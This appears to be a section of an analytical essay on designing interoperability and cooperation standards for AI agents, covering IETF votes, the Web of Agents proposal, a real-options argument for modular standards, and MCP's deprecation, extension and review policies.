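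The IETF already has working groups on two narrower problems. One is working on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and the other on a way for automated visitors to a website to prove who they are (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). The first group is standardizing a request, which is much weaker than an agreement, and doesn't try to enforce the publishers' wishes or detect whether an AI system has respected them.

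Individuals have also submitted broader proposals. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Chen, 2026) covers nearly the same topics as the Chinese documents: registration, identity, discovery, interaction, tools and monitoring. Monitoring might show that an agent failed to deliver, but someone would still have to define when that counts as a breach.

On July 23, 2026, the IETF held a meeting in Vienna on whether to form a working group for agent communication. The proposed layer would sit between protocols such as MCP and A2A and the ones that move data across the internet. It would keep track of conversations that involve several parties and mix text, voice and video. In one of the proponents' examples, a traveler tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight, and the new layer carries the cancellation to the right companies. The traveler's contract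 with the hotel would still determine whether the traveler owes a fee.

The votes, which were not binding, are in IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place for the work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
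| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Most participants wanted a group but rejected its proposed scope. More than three times as many offered to write or review documents as to build anything from them. That ratio is worrying for an organization whose success Bucknall and colleagues attribute to working implementations, although the question about building was added at the meeting and many people didn't answer it.

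Several participants worried about timing. Stephen Farrell pointed out that nobody had shown that agents could safely pass complicated permissions along a chain. He suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if its chosen framework turned out to be wrong. Others raised questions closer to cooperation, such as how to assign legal liability for an agent and how to identify who was responsible for its actions after its credentials expired. The proposed group would have left identity and authorization to other groups.

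### Minimal standards now

Sharma and colleagues want developers to agree on a very small set of standards before incompatible ecosystems become normal. They reject a single compulsory protocol, citing OSI's failure, and they also reject translators between each pair of protocols. Connecting the eight protocols they compared would take 28 translators, each of which could break when either protocol changed and could give attackers another way in. Marro and Torr are more hopeful about translation because language models can write and repair the translators. Automating repairs addresses the maintenance problem, but each translator could still give attackers a way in.

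The plan, which they call the Web of Agents, has four parts, all based on existing web technology:

- Agents send messages over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to load pages.
- Each agent publishes an "interaction document" that explains what inputs it needs and what it will return.
- Agents remember a conversation through web sessions and keep longer records in databases.
- Each agent has a web address and describes its abilities at a predictable location there.

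The interaction document doesn't need a fixed format. Unlike FIPA's programs, an agent built on a language model can read a plain description and ask about anything unclear, so developers can agree on where to put the document without agreeing on how to write it.

To test the plan, Sharma and colleagues modified A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol and Agora. Each needed about 200 lines of code, and agents on different protocols could then find one another and hold a conversation. The changes added about one millisecond to an A2A request and three to a request under IBM's protocol, while the language model took 3.3 seconds on average to answer. This is good evidence that a connection standard can be adopted with little code and little delay. It is little evidence about cooperation, since the agents had no reason to cheat each other, and FIPA's toolkits also exchanged messages successfully.

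Sharma and colleagues consider the objection that it is too soon to set standards and that competition will reveal the best practices. They reply that the winner needn't be open. Years of competition among messaging apps produced several large services whose users mostly can't message people on the others. Rachmany put the opposing view at the IETF meeting, suggesting that what people call fragmentation may be early experimentation.

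Later events partly support both sides. IBM's protocol merged into A2A, and A2A joined MCP under one foundation, so competition reduced the number of rivals without anyone adopting the Web of Agents. But eight companies hold most of the seats on that foundation's board, which is the kind of concentration Sharma and colleagues feared.

The second objection is that early standards slow progress. They largely agree, and propose keeping the standards minimal. HTTP and HTML began small, and developers extended them as new uses became common. But it is hard to know what belongs in the minimum. Their own list includes web sessions, yet MCP's maintainers removed sessions from their protocol's core in July 2026 because sessions made busy services harder to run. MCP connects agents to tools, and conversations between agents may have different needs. Still, it wasn't obvious what to keep, even though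 every item on the list relied on technology that engineers had used for decades.

Developers could extend the interaction document to cooperation. A standard could require each agent to publish its own rule for when offers lapse, instead of setting one rule for all agents. A buyer's agent could then read at nine o'clock that it has one minute to accept, and the developers would have settled almost nothing that could prove wrong. But if the buyer's document says that offers stay open until noon, somebody has to decide whose terms apply. Lawyers call this the "battle of the forms", in which two companies exchange contradictory standard terms. Even a minimal standard would need a rule for that case, for example that the terms of whoever makes the offer apply.

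### The square root of j

Gaynor and Bradner give an economic reason for dividing a standard into parts. They borrow from real options theory, which applies the mathematics of financial options to practical investments. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share price falls, the holder can decline to buy and lose only what the option cost. Similarly, users of a standard with replaceable parts can adopt a new part if it turns out well and keep the old one if it doesn't.

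Their central formula comes from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied how IBM and other companies divided computers into interchangeable components:

Vⱼ = √j × V₁

V₁ is the value of the system as a single module, and Vⱼ is its value when designers divide it into j modules. Gaynor and Bradner state the result without deriving it and refer readers to Baldwin and Clark for most of the assumptions. A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. It also shows that the formula describes the expected gain from redesigning a system, which is only part of the system's value.

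Suppose developers redesign a whole standard, and the resulting change in quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. If users can keep the old version whenever the new one is worse, they lose nothing from a bad redesign. Their expected gain is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 4 points.

If the standard is divided into four equal modules that succeed or fail independently, their variances add up to the variance of the whole. Each module therefore has a quarter of the variance and half the standard deviation, 5 points. Redesigning one module has an expected gain of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, and redesigning all four has an expected gain of 8, twice as much as before. With j modules, each has a standard deviation of 10/√j, and the total expected gain is j × 0.4 × 10/√j, or 4√j.

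The extra value comes from letting users choose each rule separately. With a single module, users who want a better identity rule must also accept the bargaining rule that comes with it, even if that rule is worse.

The formula ignores what modules cost. Gaynor and Bradner acknowledge that somebody has to design the boundaries between modules, test each new version, and check that it works with everything else. If this costs 1 point per module, the best number in the example is four:

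| Modules | Expected gain | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 |

The most doubtful assumption for agents is that the modules succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same mistaken idea, they will fail together. If their results are perfectly correlated, four modules bring the same expected gain as one, 4 points, and cost more. FIPA had 22 separate message types, but they all relied on its theory of beliefs and intentions, so replacing one would have achieved little. Dividing a cooperation standard into six parts won't help much if every part assumes that agents do what their developers say they do.

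Users must also be able to tell whether a new module is better, which is easy when judging speed but hard when judging honesty. The calculation also treats users as a single decision-maker who can accept or reject each module, but network effects can keep all of them from adopting a better one.

Gaynor and Bradner limit their advice to technologies that change quickly, have uncertain user needs, and already have paying customers. They argue that without a market, users can't choose among competing designs, so the people writing a standard can only try to predict what users will want. FIPA had no such market. Today's agents have a market for tools and simple services, but it is less clear that many companies want agents to negotiate with strangers yet.

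### Where to experiment and what to leave small

In a later paper, *The Real Options Approach to Standards for Building Networkbased Services*, Gaynor, Bradner and colleagues argue that many experiments are worth more than one well-run central service if the best experiment is likely to beat the average by more than the advantage of central management. The gap between the best experiment and the average grows as people become less certain about what will work.

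If the values of five independent designs follow a bell curve, the best is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that running part of the standard centrally is worth 3 points, for instance because a single registry costs less to run. If identity designs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five gains 1.2 points, so the central registry is the better choice. If bargaining rules vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five gains 5.8 points, so experimenting is worth more.

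These figures are invented, and they leave out the network benefit that users lose while they try different rules. But they support treating identity and bargaining differently. Gaynor and colleagues also expect uncertainty to fall as designers learn from each generation of a service, and to rise again when the technology changes. A bargaining rule that was already a permanent part of a standard might therefore need more experiments after a major change in the models.

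The internet's history offers some guidance on where to put the boundaries. TCP and IP began as a single protocol in 1974, and their designers started to separate them in 1978. This let developers add another way to transport data for applications that didn't need TCP's reliability. The designers found a better division by using the first version, and they could still change the protocol because few computers depended on it.

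Some modules become harder to change than others because more depends on them. Almost everything on the internet depends on IP, and its replacement, IPv6, has spread more slowly than its designers expected. Protocols for particular applications are the easiest to revise because far fewer others rely on them. In a cooperation standard, identity would be like IP, since many other parts would depend on it. Settling early on a signature format with few options would therefore leave less to regret than settling on a worldwide registry with rules on who may register.

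Gaynor and Bradner also recommend building a standard in stages, deciding at each stage whether to continue and what to add. Their example is email, whose first internet specification was 4 pages long. A later one had 46, and the rules for attachments alone eventually took over 100. OSI's rival email system had started with many more features. A cooperation standard could start as simply as internet email did. It could first require a signed record of who promised what, and add rules on remedies only when companies have had enough disputes to know which ones they need.

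Starting small has a drawback for cooperation standards that it didn't have for email. People could use plain text messages while they waited for attachments. A record of promises with no agreed remedy for breaking them may be much less useful, because an agent that expects to get away with breaking a promise has little reason to keep it. If too few agents behave well during the first stage, developers may decide the standard has failed before the second stage begins.

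### Notice periods and optional extensions

Along with the July 2026 revision, MCP's maintainers adopted a policy for later changes. Each feature is now active, deprecated (it still works, but developers should stop building on it) or removed, and at least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal.

The first three features to get this label include one that lets a server use the client's language model. According to Model Context Protocol, they will keep working in every version of the specification released within a year, and the maintainers will need a separate proposal to remove any of them. They therefore can't be removed before July 2027, and may never be.

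A notice period makes it safer to build on a standard, since a company knows it will have at least a year to adapt, but it also keeps known mistakes in use for a year. At the pace METR reported, the length of tasks agents can manage would grow about tenfold during one notice period. A cooperation standard would need an exception for emergencies, so that a rule agents have learned to exploit doesn't have to stay in place for a year.

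The end of the notice period doesn't change software that is already running. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers published in September 2026, explains that version 1.0 of A2A renamed task states, so that "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A program that looks for the old name won't recognize the new one. Operators whose agents use a mixture of versions have to handle both versions until they have upgraded all their agents, and they can't upgrade their partners' agents.

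A mismatch in names tends to produce an error, but agents using different versions of a rule on breach might not notice the difference until a deal went wrong. They would need to state the version in every agreement, much as MCP now requires it in every request.

MCP's second tool for change is the optional extension. An extension has its own maintainers and version numbers, and works only if both client and server declare that they support it. MCP's maintainers can try a new feature as an extension before deciding whether it belongs in the core. They moved the feature for long-running tasks from the core to an extension after developers' experience with it led to a redesign.

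Optional extensions to a core standard are an attractive way to try several approaches to bargaining without committing everyone to one, but they lead to fragmentation. If 70 percent of agents support an extension, two agents that meet at random will both have it only 49 percent of the time. If a deal requires three such extensions, and agents adopt them independently, the figure falls to 12 percent. Real adoption would be less random because companies that trade with each other will tend to choose the same extensions, but an agent meeting a stranger still couldn't count on much beyond the core.

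An optional rule is also a weak commitment. Agents that intend to keep their promises will support an extension that punishes breaches, but the others can leave it out. Refusing to deal with those agents would pressure them to adopt it, but it would also divide the market.

The maintainers have added a third safeguard, which may matter more for cooperation than the other two. A proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project's test suite includes a test for it. FIPA's rule that a sender must believe what it says could hardly have met this requirement, since nobody could have written the test. The requirement also favors rules that are easy to test over more important ones that are hard to test. For example, a test can check that an agent signs its offers, but not that it describes the goods honestly.

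The Model Context Protocol is introducing one requirement gradually. If a reply includes a field identifying the login service that sent it, clients must now check that field, to prevent attackers from passing off one service as another. The maintainers have announced that in a later version they will expect clients to reject replies without the field. A standard for commitments could treat signatures on promises the same way, with agents at first checking any signature they receive and later refusing unsigned promises. Announcing the second step in advance would give developers a reason to start signing before their partners insist on it, provided they believe the step will come.

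### Expiry dates and review triggers

An expiry date shifts the burden of gathering enough support from those who want to remove a rule to those who want to keep it, because the rule lapses unless they renew it.

The IETF already does this with working documents. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months unless its authors replace it. *Agent Networks Framework* (Zhou, 2025) set out a design for agent networks in October 2025, with an expiry date of April 23, 2026. *AI Agent protocols for 6G systems* (Stephan, Schott and colleagues, 2025) was last revised on October 20, 2025, and the IETF's site now marks it as expired and archived. Expiry clears away abandoned proposals with little disruption, because few people should have built anything on a draft. A finished standard is harder to retire, because developers can keep using a lapsed rule. If they all do, it becomes a convention that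 no committee maintains.

An expiry date can also undermine the cooperation a rule is meant to support. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an 80 percent chance of another round made cooperating worth 10 points and defecting 7. Suppose the agents will stop dealing with each other when the rule lapses, and the approaching date cuts that chance to 40 percent. Cooperating is then worth 3.3 points and defecting 3.7. A selfish agent does better by defecting whenever the chance of another round is below 50 percent.

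A standard could avoid this by letting each agreement keep the rules that applied when the agents made it. Legislators often protect existing contracts in a similar way when they change the law. But this keeps old rules in use. If two companies sign a three-year contract the day before a rule lapses, their agents will have to follow that rule for another three years. Drafters will therefore have to balance firm commitments against a quick end to old rules.

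Review triggers require a rule to be reconsidered after certain events instead of on set dates. A committee might have to reopen its rule on offers if more than a certain share of deals ended in dispute, or if a widely used new model cooperated much less under the rule in sandbox trials. This suits agents better than a review every three years, because models change at an irregular pace. But somebody has to collect the figures, and companies may not want to share them. Businesses would also find it harder to plan, because they wouldn't know when a rule might change.

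Companies could also manipulate a trigger. A company might file many disputes to force a review of a rule it disliked, or settle complaints privately to keep the count down for a rule it liked. Even if the count reached the threshold, the committee might review the rule and leave it unchanged, as FIPA did after asking for alternatives to its definitions. A stronger version would make the rule optional after a fixed period unless the committee voted to keep it mandatory and published its reasons.

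It matters who can start the review. Sellers' agents would generate few disputes under a rule that helped them keep prices high, because they would all benefit. The complaints would have to come from customers, who have no seat on the bodies that run MCP and A2A. Letting consumer groups or competition authorities demand a review would make such a mistake more likely to be found, but it would also give opponents of a good rule another way to delay it.
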